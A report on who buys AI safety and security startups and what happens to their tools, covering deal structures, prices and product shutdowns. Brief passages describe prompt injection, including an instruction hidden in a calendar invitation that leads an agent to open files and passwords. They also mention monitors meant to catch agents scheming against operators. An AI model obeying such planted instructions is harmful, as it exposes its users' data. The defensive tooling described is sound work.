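# Who buys AI safety and security startups, and what happens to their tools

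## What do these startups sell, and what forms can a sale take?

AI safety and security startups sell software for testing, monitoring and protecting AI systems. Most of their customers are businesses that build something on top of a language model, such as a support chatbot or a search tool for internal documents, and need to know how it can fail or how an outsider could abuse it. Venture capital funds most of these startups in their early years, and they are usually sold eventually. Labs (companies that train frontier AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI) buy some of them, and cybersecurity incumbents (established security vendors such as Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point or CrowdStrike) buy others. The buyer decides whether the tool stays on the market, and a lab that buys a testing tool also owns a tool that can evaluate its competitors' models.

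### Five kinds of product

A guardrail is software that screens what goes into and comes out of a model while it runs. Lakera Guard, from a startup with offices in Zurich and San Francisco, is a typical example. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* reports Lakera's claim that its platform detects more than 98% of attacks, responds in under 50 milliseconds and raises false alarms in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Speed matters because every message waits for the check. False alarms matter too, because at a rate of 0.5%, a service with a million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 5,000 of them.

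Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, and a red-teaming tool automates the attacks. To use Promptfoo, made by a startup that OpenAI later bought, a developer writes a short file describing the application to be tested. The tool then generates hostile prompts using 134 plugins, each aimed at one class of weakness. It sends the prompts to the application, grades the replies and lists fixes in order of priority. Sacra, an investment research firm, gives the example of an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. Promptfoo can test whether the assistant leaks confidential files, or whether a malicious document can override its instructions.

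Model-file scanners look for harmful code in models that companies download from public repositories. A tampered file can run such code as soon as a program loads it. Promptfoo's ModelAudit scans files in more than 40 formats without loading the model.

An evaluation and observability platform scores a model's outputs and records the model's activity, so a team can change a prompt, rerun the same questions and see whether the answers got worse. Humanloop sold one. Its users included Gusto, Vanta and Duolingo, according to *Humanloop*, a profile by Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed the company.

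Monitors for AI agents are the newest of the five. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as querying a database or running code, and a monitor watches those actions. Promptfoo's monitor sits between the agents and the outside tools they call. It allows only approved connections, logs each call and raises an alert when a call breaks the company's rules.

Few startups sell only one kind of product, so a buyer who wants one usually gets others as well. Promptfoo, for example, sells test attacks, file scans and agent controls, and it turns the weaknesses its attacks find into new guardrail rules.

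### Safety, security and the work nobody buys

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two terms by intent. Safety means that a system avoids causing unintended harm, while security means that it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental damage, but an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so security requires a code that depends on a secret key.

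Safety and security are much harder to separate in the products. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. Lin and colleagues class this as a security breach, but the result may be misinformation or dangerous advice, which is a safety failure. A guardrail that inspects replies will block the same sentence whether an attacker elicited it or the model produced it unprompted. Safety and security overlap most in guardrails and red teaming. File scanning is almost entirely security, and evaluation platforms mostly catch ordinary mistakes.

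*The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of the research group Apollo Research, argues that commercial products can help reduce extreme risks from AI. It accompanied the group's move to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to the post, building monitors for problems with many paying customers, such as agents that leak private data, should teach a company how to catch an agent that schemes against its operators. The post presents monitoring as the most promising product for this kind of transfer, but concedes that nobody has yet verified it in practice. It also accepts that revenue will pull work away from extreme risks where they differ from customers' problems. A commenter worried that "safety monitors" might really be reliability features, which make AI more profitable to deploy. Apollo's side replied that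 this effect is small compared with the work of the hundreds of lab employees who push the frontier full-time. The reply addresses the concern about speeding up AI development, but not whether the monitors target the right failures.

BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups*, an essay by Mawby and Landes, adds interpretability tools (software for seeing what happens inside a model), certification and safety-linked insurance to the list of things startups can sell. Even these advocates grant that plenty of necessary work currently has no paying customer. The clearest example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason. The Apollo author says the argument for products should not convince anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on this kind of theory. Grants, universities and the labs' own budgets fund such work, and startup sales hardly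 affect it except by changing where people work.

### Why the investors need an exit

An exit is when a startup's founders and investors turn their shares into money or jobs. A startup needs one once it takes money from a venture fund, because the fund has a limited life. NVCA's *2026 Yearbook*, from the American venture capital trade association, describes the usual fund as a ten-year partnership that can be extended by one or two years. Pension funds, endowments and other investors supply the money and get it back when the fund's companies go public or are bought. A startup that earns a modest profit and stays independent for thirty years is therefore a poor venture investment, even though it is a good business.

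Almost none of these startups can go public. *Exit Strategy* (Lemley and McCreary, 2021) calculates that stock-market listings made up about 9% of venture-backed exits between 2014 and 2018. In 2025, by NVCA's count, 1,396 of 1,463 exits were mergers or acquisitions, and the median company that listed was worth $1.05 billion beforehand. Investors can also sell their shares privately to other investors, but about twenty famous companies dominate that trade. Funds are still under pressure to return money to their investors. *How Long Do LPs Wait for VC Funds to Return Capital* (Walker, 2026) reports that only 16% of funds started in 2017 had paid back their investors' original capital by the end of 2025, and NVCA's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show record investment alongside a continuing shortage of exits.

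The terms of the investment also affect which sales the founders can accept. Venture investors usually hold preferred stock with a liquidation preference, which entitles them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything. They can often veto an acquisition too. Promptfoo had raised $23.4 million by July 2025. If all of that carried the ordinary preference, a sale at $20 million would have left nothing for holders of common stock, and any gain for the founders would have had to come from the jobs included in the deal. Sales like this seldom make news. Only 13.8% of acquisitions in 2025 had a public price, and NVCA suspects that acqui-hires and distressed sales make up most of the rest.

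Lemley and McCreary consider this arrangement pathological. They argue that dominant firms pay the most for startups that might one day displace them, and that many of the purchased technologies disappear within a few years. Their evidence covers the technology industry as a whole and predates this market, so it is only a reason for suspicion. A lab that buys a testing tool doesn't remove a rival, because the tool can't substitute for a frontier model. The motive of removing a rival fits Check Point better, since it already sold its own AI security service when it agreed to buy Lakera.

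### Three forms of sale

**Purchase of the whole company.** The shareholders sell their shares and the buyer becomes the owner. Scharf (2026), in *Stock sale versus asset sale in M&A transactions*, compares this to buying a box with everything in it. The company keeps its staff, code, data and customer contracts, along with its debts and lawsuits. A customer may notice nothing at first, unless the contract has a change-of-control clause, which gives the customer rights when the vendor changes hands. The buyer inherits each contract until it expires but has no duty to renew it.

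**Purchase of assets.** The company sells the buyer the assets listed in their agreement, which may include code, customer lists and other data. Staff need new employment contracts. Customer contracts transfer only where the startup can lawfully assign them; otherwise the buyer must negotiate new ones. Buyers like this form because most liabilities stay with the startup, although in some countries tax and labour debts pass to the buyer with the assets. A customer does badly if its contract stays with the startup after the startup sells the code.

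In an **acqui-hire**, the buyer takes on the team and leaves the company, product or intellectual property behind. Lawyers use the word for two arrangements, which Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* distinguishes. In a traditional acqui-hire, the buyer acquires the startup for its engineers and soon winds it down, so the paperwork may look exactly like that for a purchase of the whole company. In a "reverse" acqui-hire, the buyer hires the key people and pays for a non-exclusive licence to the technology, but does not buy the startup, which continues without them. Foley & Lardner's *Lehot Shares Insights on AI Startup Acqui-Hiring* (2026) describes AI companies' growing use of reverse acqui-hires.

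Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, a chatbot maker, is the model for the reverse kind. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) recounts that nearly all of Inflection's seventy employees left to join Microsoft. Microsoft paid the remaining company $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue. Inflection remained a legal entity, appointed new managers and turned to selling its technology to businesses.

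After such a deal, the chosen staff work for the buyer, while the code, customer contracts and customер data stay with a company that has lost most of the people who understood them. That company can hire replacements, as Inflection did, or close. If it closes, the buyer's payment may have to cover the startup's creditors, the cost of ending customer contracts and enough of a return to keep investors from objecting, according to Chief Executive's *The Art Of The Acqui-Hire*. Customers take no part in negotiating how the price is divided. Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, found that the hardest bargaining was over how to split it between engineers and investors, and predicted that investors would come to expect their money back.

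### Signing, closing and end-of-service notices

A sale has at least two dates, signing and closing. The parties commit to the deal at signing, and usually announce it then, but ownership doesn't pass until closing. In between, the startup remains a separate company while the parties meet the conditions of the agreement, so any promises the buyer makes at signing concern a product it does not yet own. For large American deals, one condition comes from the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice before the purchase and give them time to review it. Check Point announced the Lakera deal before the fourth quarter of 2025 and expected to close it during that quarter.

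Reverse acqui-hires can skip the interval. Microsoft and Inflection filed no notice because, in their view, hiring people and licensing software is not an acquisition. Within hours of the first announcement, it was clear that the staff were leaving. Fridman argues that regulators could treat such deals as purchases of know-how and require the same review as for acquisitions.

The third date matters most to a customer. A vendor announces in an end-of-service notice when a product will stop, and often gives customers time to export their records. In an acqui-hire, the notice may arrive with the news of the deal. After a purchase of the whole company, it may come years later or never, so a tool that still runs six months after the deal closes may still be shut down later.

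### What to check after a sale

The legal form of a sale does not determine what happens to the tool. A buyer can acquire a whole company and shut down its product, and a company that has lost its team can keep selling. A sale can affect both the tool's availability and its independence, and an outsider can check specific aspects of each.

| | Part | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Availability** | Hosted service | Can existing customers still use the tool on the vendor's computers, and can new ones sign up? |
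| | Standalone sale | Can a customer buy the tool without the owner's wider platform? |
| | Open code | Is the source code still public, under which licence, and do new versions appear? |
| | Support | Does anyone fix faults, answer customers and keep the tests up to date? |
| **Independence** | Ownership | Who controls the tool, and does that owner also make models that the tool judges? |
| | Model neutrality | Do models from competing makers get equal support and equal treatment? |
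| | Freedom to publish | Can the team publish unfavourable findings about any maker's models, including the owner's? |

Some parts of a product can remain available when others do not. Promptfoo's basic program is free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, and its core tests run on the user's own machine. If the owner stopped publishing it, outsiders could maintain their own copy, called a fork. They would not get the paid dashboards or the staff who add new attacks to the library, and a red-teaming tool with only last year's attacks gives users false confidence. Outsiders could salvage less from a hosted service, because it stops working when the vendor shuts it down.

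Ownership is the easiest part of independence to establish, but startups rarely had fully independent owners even before a sale. NVCA notes that a corporate investor may also be a startup's customer, supplier and possible acquirer. A change of owner also doesn't prove that a tool has become biased. Sacra worries that companies using several makers' models will suspect Promptfoo of bias under OpenAI and buy elsewhere, even if it tests every model as well as before. Anyone can compare the lists of supported models before and after a sale, and can run the same tests on rival models. Freedom to publish is harder to judge from outside, since a team that publishes nothing critical of its owner may have been told not to or may have found nothing to report.

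## Who has bought AI safety and security startups, and for how much?

Of the seventeen sales in the table below, fourteen were to cybersecurity incumbents, two to AI labs and one to another software company. The earliest is Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence in August 2024, and the latest is F5's agreement to buy Zenity in December 2026. The known prices, all from sales to cybersecurity incumbents, run from $47.8 million to about $700 million. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a price for its purchase.

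In the table, "company" means the buyer bought the whole company, and a date on its own is the announcement date. Disclosed prices come from the buyer, reported prices from the press, and a dash means there is no confirmed price.

| Date | Startup | Main product | Buyer | Form of sale | Price | Status of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Red teaming, guardrail | Cisco | Company | – | – |
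| Apr 2025, closed July 2025 | Protect AI | File scanning, red teaming | Palo Alto Networks | Company | About $500M | Reported |
| May 2025, closed June 2025 | Apex | Controls on AI use | Tenable | Company | $47.8M | Disclosed |
| Aug 2025, closed Sept 2025 | Prompt Security | Controls on AI use | SentinelOne | Company | About $180M | Disclosed |
| Aug 2025 | Humanloop | Evaluation platform | Anthropic | Acqui-hire | – | – |
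| Sept 2025 | Aim | Controls on AI use | Cato Networks | Company | – | – |
| Sept 2025 | CalypsoAI | Guardrail, red teaming | F5 | Company | About $180M | Disclosed |
| Sept 2025, closed the same month | Pangea | Guardrail | CrowdStrike | Company | $222.7M | Disclosed |
| Sept 2025, closed in the fourth quarter | Lakera | Guardrail, red teaming | Check Point | Company | About $190M | Disclosed |
| Nov 2025 | SPLX | Red teaming | Zscaler | Company | – | – |
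| Mar 2026 | Promptfoo | Red teaming, evaluation | OpenAI | Company | – | – |
| June 2026, closing unconfirmed | Entro | Agent monitor | SailPoint | Company | About $200M | Reported |
| Aug 2026 | Enkrypt AI | Security and compliance checks | Anaconda | Company | – | – |
| Aug 2026, closing unconfirmed | Virtue AI | Guardrail, red teaming | Fortinet | Company | – | – |
| Nov 2026, closing unconfirmed | Fiddler | Evaluation platform, guardrail | CrowdStrike | Company | About $400M | Estimated from a reported total |
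| Nov 2026, closing unconfirmed | Dreadnode | Red teaming | CrowdStrike | Company | About $100M | Estimated from a reported total |
| Dec 2026, **not closed** | Zenity | Agent monitor | F5 | Company | About $700M | Disclosed |

Unlike the five kinds of product described earlier, software from Apex, Aim and Prompt Security also governs how a company's employees use chatbots and other AI tools, for instance by stopping them from pasting in confidential data.

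### Press estimates ran high

Three of these sales have both a press figure from around the announcement and a later figure from the buyer. The press figure was too high each time.

Press estimates of the prices paid for Lakera, Prompt Security and Apex were between about 40% and 120% higher than the buyers' own figures. Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* estimated Lakera's price at $300 million, but Check Point's results for 2025 put it at about $190 million in net cash. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cited an estimate of $250 million to $300 million from Globes, an Israeli business newspaper. A month later, *SentinelOne announces acquisitions of Prompt Security and Observo with equity issuance* (2025) reported a price of about $180 million in cash and shares for Prompt Security, based on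 SentinelOne's securities filing. The gap was widest for Apex. Calcalist published *Tenable acquires Sam Altman-backed Apex for over $105 million*, but Tenable's annual report records a total of $47.8 million.

Part of the gap may come from what each figure includes. CrowdStrike's quarterly accounts give a total of $222.7 million for Pangea. This consists of $212.1 million in cash, after subtracting the $9.4 million in cash that Pangea held, and $10.6 million for replacement awards that Pangea's employees had earned before the sale. The total excludes the portion of those awards that employees earn only by staying, as well as new share grants to people who kept their jobs, because accounting rules treat both as wages for future work. Some employees also swapped their Pangea shares for CrowdStrike shares that they receive only if they stay.

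A press report will give a higher price than the accounts if the journalist's source includes retention pay, and both figures can be correct. The accounts better show what outside investors received, while the press figure may be closer to what the buyer spent in total. Retention pay is unlikely to explain all of the gap at Apex, though, because it would have to be worth more than the company itself.

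Protect AI's price is the largest that is known only from press reports. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) cites the technology news site GeekWire for a figure of about $500 million. According to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*, the deal closed in July 2025, just before the end of the buyer's fiscal year. Palo Alto Networks (2025) spent $1,054.4 million in cash that year on all its acquisitions, which also included security software assets from IBM. That total is consistent with a price of $500 million but doesn't confirm it. None of the three overestimates came from GeekWire, so there is no particular reason to reduce its figure by the same proportion.

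The prices for Fiddler and Dreadnode are even less certain. In *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, Deutscher (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report for the combined price and adds that Fiddler probably accounts for about four-fifths of it. That would be roughly $396 million for Fiddler and $99 million for Dreadnode.

### Most of the price is goodwill

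When one company buys another, accountants value the assets they can price separately, such as software and customer relationships, and record the rest of the price as goodwill. CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology at $13.2 million and recorded $210.2 million of goodwill, or 94% of the price. It attributes the goodwill mainly to Pangea's workforce, planned growth in new markets and the expected benefits of combining the two businesses. Tenable valued Apex's technology at $6.8 million and recorded $41.3 million of goodwill, or 86% of the price.

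In these accounts, CrowdStrike names the workforce first among the things it paid for, which makes it harder to believe that labs buy people while security companies buy products. But the goodwill figure doesn't measure the value of the staff. Goodwill is the part of the price left over after the identifiable net assets are counted, and it is normally high when a large company buys a young one. It made up between 87% and 91% of the price in three other recent CrowdStrike acquisitions, none of which was an AI security company, and about 78% in two comparable Tenable purchases.

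The buyers' accounts show that little existing business came with the technology. When Tenable bought Apex, customers owed the startup $62,000 and had prepaid another $34,000 for service it had yet to deliver. Vulcan Cyber, a conventional security startup that Tenable had bought four months earlier, was owed $2.2 million and had $7.7 million in prepayments. CrowdStrike assigned no separate value to Pangea's customer relationships, although it had valued those of Adaptive Shield, which it bought in 2024, at $7.5 million. Such a buyer paid for technology it could sell to its own customers, so it gives up little revenue if it later stops selling the product separately.

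### Price divided by capital raised

A common measure of a startup sale is the price divided by the capital the startup had raised. Apex had raised $8.6 million, according to Calcalist. Tenable's figure of $47.8 million gives a multiple of 5.6, while the press figure of $105 million would have given 12.2, making the investment look more than twice as successful.

The multiple is also higher than the investors' return, because founders and employees own part of the company. If Apex's investors held, for illustration, 40% of the shares, they would have received about $19 million for their $8.6 million, or 2.2 times their money. The sale price was far above what investors had put in, so an ordinary liquidation preference would have left plenty for the founders.

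Two other deals allow a comparison.

| Startup | Capital raised | Price | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex | $8.6M | $47.8M, disclosed | 5.6 |
| Prompt Security | Under $30M | About $180M, disclosed | Over 6 |
| Entro | About $24M | About $200M, reported | About 8 |

Prompt Security's $180 million price works out to more than six times what the startup had raised. SiliconANGLE reported that the early price estimate of $250 million to $300 million was more than ten times its funding, which implies that it had raised less than $30 million.

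Entro's lead may not be real, because its reported price may be too high. *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* (Deutscher, 2026) cites CTech, the English-language site of Calcalist, which also published the high figures for Lakera and Apex. If the Entro figure is too high by a similar proportion to the three reports that buyers' figures corrected, the true price would be roughly $90 million to $145 million, and the multiple about 4 to 6. In that case, all three startups sold for broadly similar multiples.

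The comparison excludes Promptfoo because the available figure is a valuation, not a sale price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that the company was valued at $86 million after its July 2025 funding round, about 3.7 times the capital it had raised. Investors set that valuation eight months before the sale, and OpenAI may have paid more or less.

### Why security companies buy

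The incumbents give much the same reason for each purchase. AI has opened a gap in the broad platform they sell, and buying a startup fills it quickly. Palo Alto Networks openly describes this as a strategy. It wants customers to replace separate products from many vendors with a few of its own platforms. It launched Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform, on the day it announced the Protect AI purchase, and finished integrating Protect AI's technology into it six months later.

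CrowdStrike has followed the same plan in stages. It says it bought Pangea to extend its Falcon platform to the prompts that pass between people and models (CrowdStrike, 2025). Fourteen months later it announced that it was buying Fiddler, which tests agents before launch and screens their traffic afterwards, and Dreadnode, which attacks agents to find weaknesses. Deutscher reports that Falcon Guardian, a CrowdStrike product that maps the AI agents in a company, will use Dreadnode's findings in its recommendations. If the reported price is right, CrowdStrike will have spent a little over $700 million on the three startups.

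SailPoint, which sells software for controlling employees' access to applications, launched an equivalent product for AI agents in March 2026. Three months later it announced the purchase of Entro, whose software finds the agents in a company's network and the passwords and tokens they use. SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* calls its purchase of Prompt Security "a new frontier of platform expansion", though it also stresses that the tool works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

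There is also a technical case for buying testing and monitoring products together. Kerravala (2026) argues in *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* that testing an agent once before launch is not enough. The developer may update the model, someone may connect a new tool, or the business may let an agent that previously answered questions carry out transactions. Each change can introduce a weakness that the original test could not have found, so a company needs to keep testing the agent and monitor it while it works. Virtue AI and Lakera both sell testing and monitoring. Calcalist reports that Check Point evaluated more than twenty startups before choosing Lakera.

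Incumbents buy these startups mostly because they can sell the tools to customers they already have, while a startup has to win each customer separately. CRN puts Palo Alto Networks' customer base at 75,000. Tenable says in its accounts that the goodwill from Apex and two other purchases reflects what it expects to gain by selling the new capabilities to its customers. Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, told investors that Protect AI had helped start conversations with customers about AI security. A purchase can pay off in this way even if few customers buy the startup's original product.

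The announcements are better evidence of the buyers' motives than of the products' quality. In September 2025, before either purchase had closed, CrowdStrike promised the industry's "first complete" system for AI detection and response, and Check Point promised a full end-to-end set of AI security tools. Incumbents bought or agreed to buy eight AI security startups between April and November 2025. Some of these buyers probably feared being the only vendor without an AI product, though none gave that as a reason.

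### F5's purchase of Zenity

The largest deal in the table is also the latest. F5 sells equipment and software for managing and securing network traffic. On 3 December 2026, it announced that it would buy Zenity, a New York company that monitors AI agents, for about $700 million. In 2025, it had bought CalypsoAI, a maker of guardrails, for roughly a quarter of that.

*F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) explains why F5 thinks it needs Zenity's software as well as its own. An attacker might hide an instruction in a calendar invitation. An agent with permission to read the calendar could then follow the instruction, opening files and passwords that it also has permission to use. Each request would look legitimate on its own. F5's existing products sit in the path of those requests and can block them, but they have no information about what the agent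 is supposed to be doing. Zenity's software records each agent's purpose and access, but it can intervene only as far as its connections to other companies' platforms allow. F5 says the combined system could block the hidden instruction while still letting the agent read the invitation. F5 also plans to train Zenity's detection models on the traffic that passes through its own products.

The reasoning is plausible, but the combined product is still a plan. The deal needs regulatory approval, and F5 expects it to close in the first three months of 2027.

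F5 is taking a financial risk to buy Zenity. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the price is $200 million above Zenity's last valuation and that F5 will borrow up to $500 million to pay it. F5 cut its forecast of adjusted earnings per share for the year by 4.1% and does not expect its profit margins to grow again until fiscal 2029. It expects Zenity to add $20 million to revenue in the six to nine months between the deal's closing and the end of F5's current fiscal year in September 2027, so F5 is paying roughly 17 to 26 times Zenity's annual revenue. F5 can justify that price only if it sells Zenity's technology to many more customers than Zenity has now.

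### Why labs buy

The two labs in the table wanted different things from their deals. Anthropic took on Humanloop's team but not its product, so it made the deal for the staff.

OpenAI wanted Promptfoo's staff and its technology. It planned to build the startup's tools into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that create and run AI agents. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI wanted to add automated security tests, checks during software development, and reports that let a company trace what was tested. OpenAI's Srinivas Narayanan praised the startup's engineering expertise.

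Apart from the interest in staff, OpenAI's reasoning is close to the incumbents'. OpenAI sells a platform to businesses, and Promptfoo had security features that the platform lacked. Unlike the incumbents, OpenAI also makes some of the models that Promptfoo's users test.

Labs may be buying more security companies than these two deals suggest. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Anthropic and the Canadian lab Cohere among six companies that announced significant security deals in October 2026. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and a lab may buy a security company to protect its own systems, without planning to sell anything.

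### A buyer that is neither

Anaconda, which distributes software packages and tools for programmers who work with data and AI, bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026. It wanted to add security, governance and compliance features to its platform for businesses that build with AI, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports. Its motive resembles the incumbents', but its customers are mainly developers. Anaconda does not compete with the makers of frontier models, so the purchase creates no obvious reason to favour one maker's models over another's. One sale is too few to treat such buyers as a separate group.

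### A small part of a large market

These purchases get a lot of attention for how few there are. SecurityWeek counted 426 cybersecurity mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 (3%) involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. The table has nine sales from 2025, so it probably misses some that SecurityWeek counted.

The prices are also small, totaling about $2.7 billion for all the deals in the table that have one. In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to pay $43.9 billion for Zscaler alone, about sixteen times as much.

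That deal also shows that a startup's technology may be sold more than once. Zscaler bought SPLX, which makes red-teaming tools, in November 2025. If CrowdStrike completes its purchase of Zscaler, SPLX's technology will have its third owner in little more than a year. CrowdStrike would then have both SPLX's technology and Dreadnode's, which does a similar job, and would have to decide whether it needs both.

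### Limits of the sample

The table has only seventeen sales, and only two of the buyers are labs. It leaves out Portkey, which makes software for routing requests to different models, and Opaque Systems, which protects the sensitive data that AI systems use. It also leaves out startups that closed without finding a buyer, and may miss very small sales, which often go unannounced.

Whether a price is public depends partly on the buyer. Most of the incumbents are publicly traded and must report large purchases in their accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI were private when they made the deals in the table, so they had no such duty. The available prices therefore can't show whether labs pay more or less than incumbents for a similar startup.

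Company size is a bigger problem for comparing outcomes, because labs have mostly bought small teams, while incumbents have often bought larger businesses. Lakera had about 70 employees, and Zenity has more than 30 threat researchers in its research group alone. A buyer has much more reason to keep selling a product with many paying customers than one that a small team was still trying to establish. If products survive more often under incumbents, it could be because those products had more customers to begin with.

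Incumbents also buy small teams, which partly solves the problem of finding comparable deals. Apex had almost no customer business when Tenable bought it. At $47.8 million, it is a fairer comparison for Promptfoo, last valued at $86 million, than Zenity is at $700 million. Globes' *Check Point buys 3 Israeli startups for over $150m* reports that Check Point bought two startups outright, Cyata and Cyclops, and took on only the employees of a third, Rotate. Rotate is the natural comparison for Humanloop, because in both cases the buyer wanted the people.

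It is also too early to judge what the buyer will do with the product in several of the seventeen sales. Six date from June 2026 or later, and at least one of those has not closed.

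## What happens when a lab hires the team and the product closes?

Customers usually lose the tool within a few months, and keep only what they can export or already run on their own machines. The best-documented case among safety tools is Humanloop, the evaluation platform whose team joined Anthropic in August 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have closed other startups' products in much the same way, including some from companies they bought outright.

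### Humanloop

Three people founded Humanloop in 2020 as a spinout from University College London. City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* lists financial services firms, healthcare providers and technology companies among Humanloop's customers. Customers kept their prompts, test questions, rules for scoring answers and logs of their applications in live use on the platform.

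On 17 July 2025, Humanloop emailed its users that it had "entered into a process to be acquired" and would shut down its platform on 8 September. The email did not name a buyer. BillinghamJ (2025), who received the email, posted its full text on the technology forum Hacker News as *Tell HN* and added that nothing about the deal seemed to be public yet. Humanloop stopped billing on 30 July. In a notice on 13 August, Humanloop (2025) promised to contact customers about partial refunds if their yearly subscriptions ran past the closing date.

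Customers had 53 days from the email to move. Humanloop (2025) gave them an export tool and a migration guide. They could download every version of their prompts, datasets and evaluators (the rules for scoring answers), along with their logs and past evaluation results. The files came in JSON and JSONL, text formats that most software can read, but customers might still have to rearrange the data to suit their next platform. Anyone with more than a million log entries had to arrange the export with Humanloop's support staff. After 8 September, Humanloop deleted all accounts and their data.

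A small software team could probably have switched in that time, but a bank or hospital that must vet a new supplier before sending it any data would have found it much harder. The export included the tests but not the system that ran them, so each customer needed a working replacement before its old scores were of much use.

Anthropic was named as the buyer in mid-August. Humanloop's three founders, Raza Habib, Peter Hayes and Jordan Burgess, joined it with about a dozen engineers and researchers, according to Mind the Product's *Anthropic buys Humanloop talent, spending on data centres to reach $3 trillion*. Anthropic confirmed that it had bought neither the company nor its intellectual property, but Humanloop's website referred to "our acquisition", and the July email had used the same language. A customer who read that email might reasonably have expected a new owner to take over its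 contract, but by Anthropic's account there was none.

### Who objected

The strongest complaints came from executives with no stated connection to Humanloop. BusinessCloud quotes Edmund Humenberger, who runs a chip-design software company, calling the deal bad news for investors who "now own an empty shell". Jonathan Conway, the technology chief of another firm, feared that such deals would make it harder for founders to raise money. They reason that venture investors accept many failures in return for part of the gains from a few successes, and lose those gains if a large company can hire the team without buying the startup.

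Humanloop's investors did not complain in public, and BusinessCloud found no evidence that any were unhappy. A partner at one of them, Albion, congratulated the founders, and Y Combinator reposted the announcement. But this is weak evidence about who got paid, because an investor who wants to back the next startup has good reason to be gracious. Humanloop had raised $7.91 million, according to *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025). Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion earlier that year and could easily have repaid that sum, but the terms are private, so nobody outside the deal knows whether it did. It is also unclear what happened to any staff Anthropic didn't hire.

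The founder of Agenta, a competing platform, was kinder, calling the closure "a bummer" and crediting Humanloop with setting some of the field's standard practices. People from four competing platforms offered in the Hacker News thread to help Humanloop's customers move.

### Opaque

Opaque Systems was a larger company with a more specialised product. It came out of a computing laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, and sold what it called confidential AI. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a program normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever runs the computer may then be able to read it. Confidential computing uses processors that keep the data in an area of memory the machine's operator cannot read. Through a step called attestation, the hardware can also sign a statement of which code is running there, so a customer can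 check the code before sending any data. A hospital could then use a model on patient records without having to trust the cloud provider.

Opaque's later products also covered AI agents. In June 2026, it released a version of its platform that kept verifiable records of what an agent was allowed to do, what it did and whether the rules stayed in force throughout, according to Converge Digest. This made the platform partly an agent monitor, with logs verified by hardware.

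The company did not appear to be in trouble. OPAQUE (2026) announced a $24 million funding round in February 2026 and reported total funding of $55.5 million and a valuation of about $300 million. In May it bought encryption technology from a research institute in Abu Dhabi. SiliconANGLE's *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi’s TII* (2026) named Anthropic as a customer.

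In October 2026, Opaque's staff went to Anthropic, and reports of the deal disagree about its form:

- On 14 October, LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) described Opaque's technologies and teams going into Anthropic.
- On 19 October, Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, wrote that Anthropic had acquired the company.
- On 22 October, 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, reported on a Japanese security news site that Anthropic was taking in the team and technology while Opaque moved to end its business.

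The question remains open. The French and Japanese reports would fit a deal in which Anthropic bought assets and hired staff, leaving the company to close. Kovacs's "acquired" could mean that Anthropic bought the whole company, but people in this market use the word loosely, as Humanloop did. If Anthropic did get technology from Opaque, the deal differed from the Humanloop one, in which Anthropic says it took none.

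The outcome for customers is a little clearer. According to 三村, the paid business ends and the open-source work continues. In July, OPAQUE listed five public projects, including tools for governing agents and for giving each agent a verifiable identity, and named the Abu Dhabi institute among the founding contributors. Outside contributors make it more likely that someone will maintain the code, though the people who knew OPAQUE's projects best now have other jobs.

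### Other startups that joined Anthropic

Stainless and Mendral made tools for software developers, not safety tools, so their cases help show whether these closures have anything to do with safety work.

Stainless generated software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that let programmers use an online service through ordinary commands in a language such as Python or Java. According to Anthropic (2026), Stainless had built every official Anthropic SDK since the early days of Anthropic's programming interface, and hundreds of companies used it. Noqta (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare relied on Stainless, and cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic was in talks to pay more than $300 million for the company.

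Anthropic announced on 18 May 2026 that it was buying Stainless. The same day, Stainless closed its hosted products to new customers and new projects and began winding them down. Existing customers kept the SDKs they had generated.

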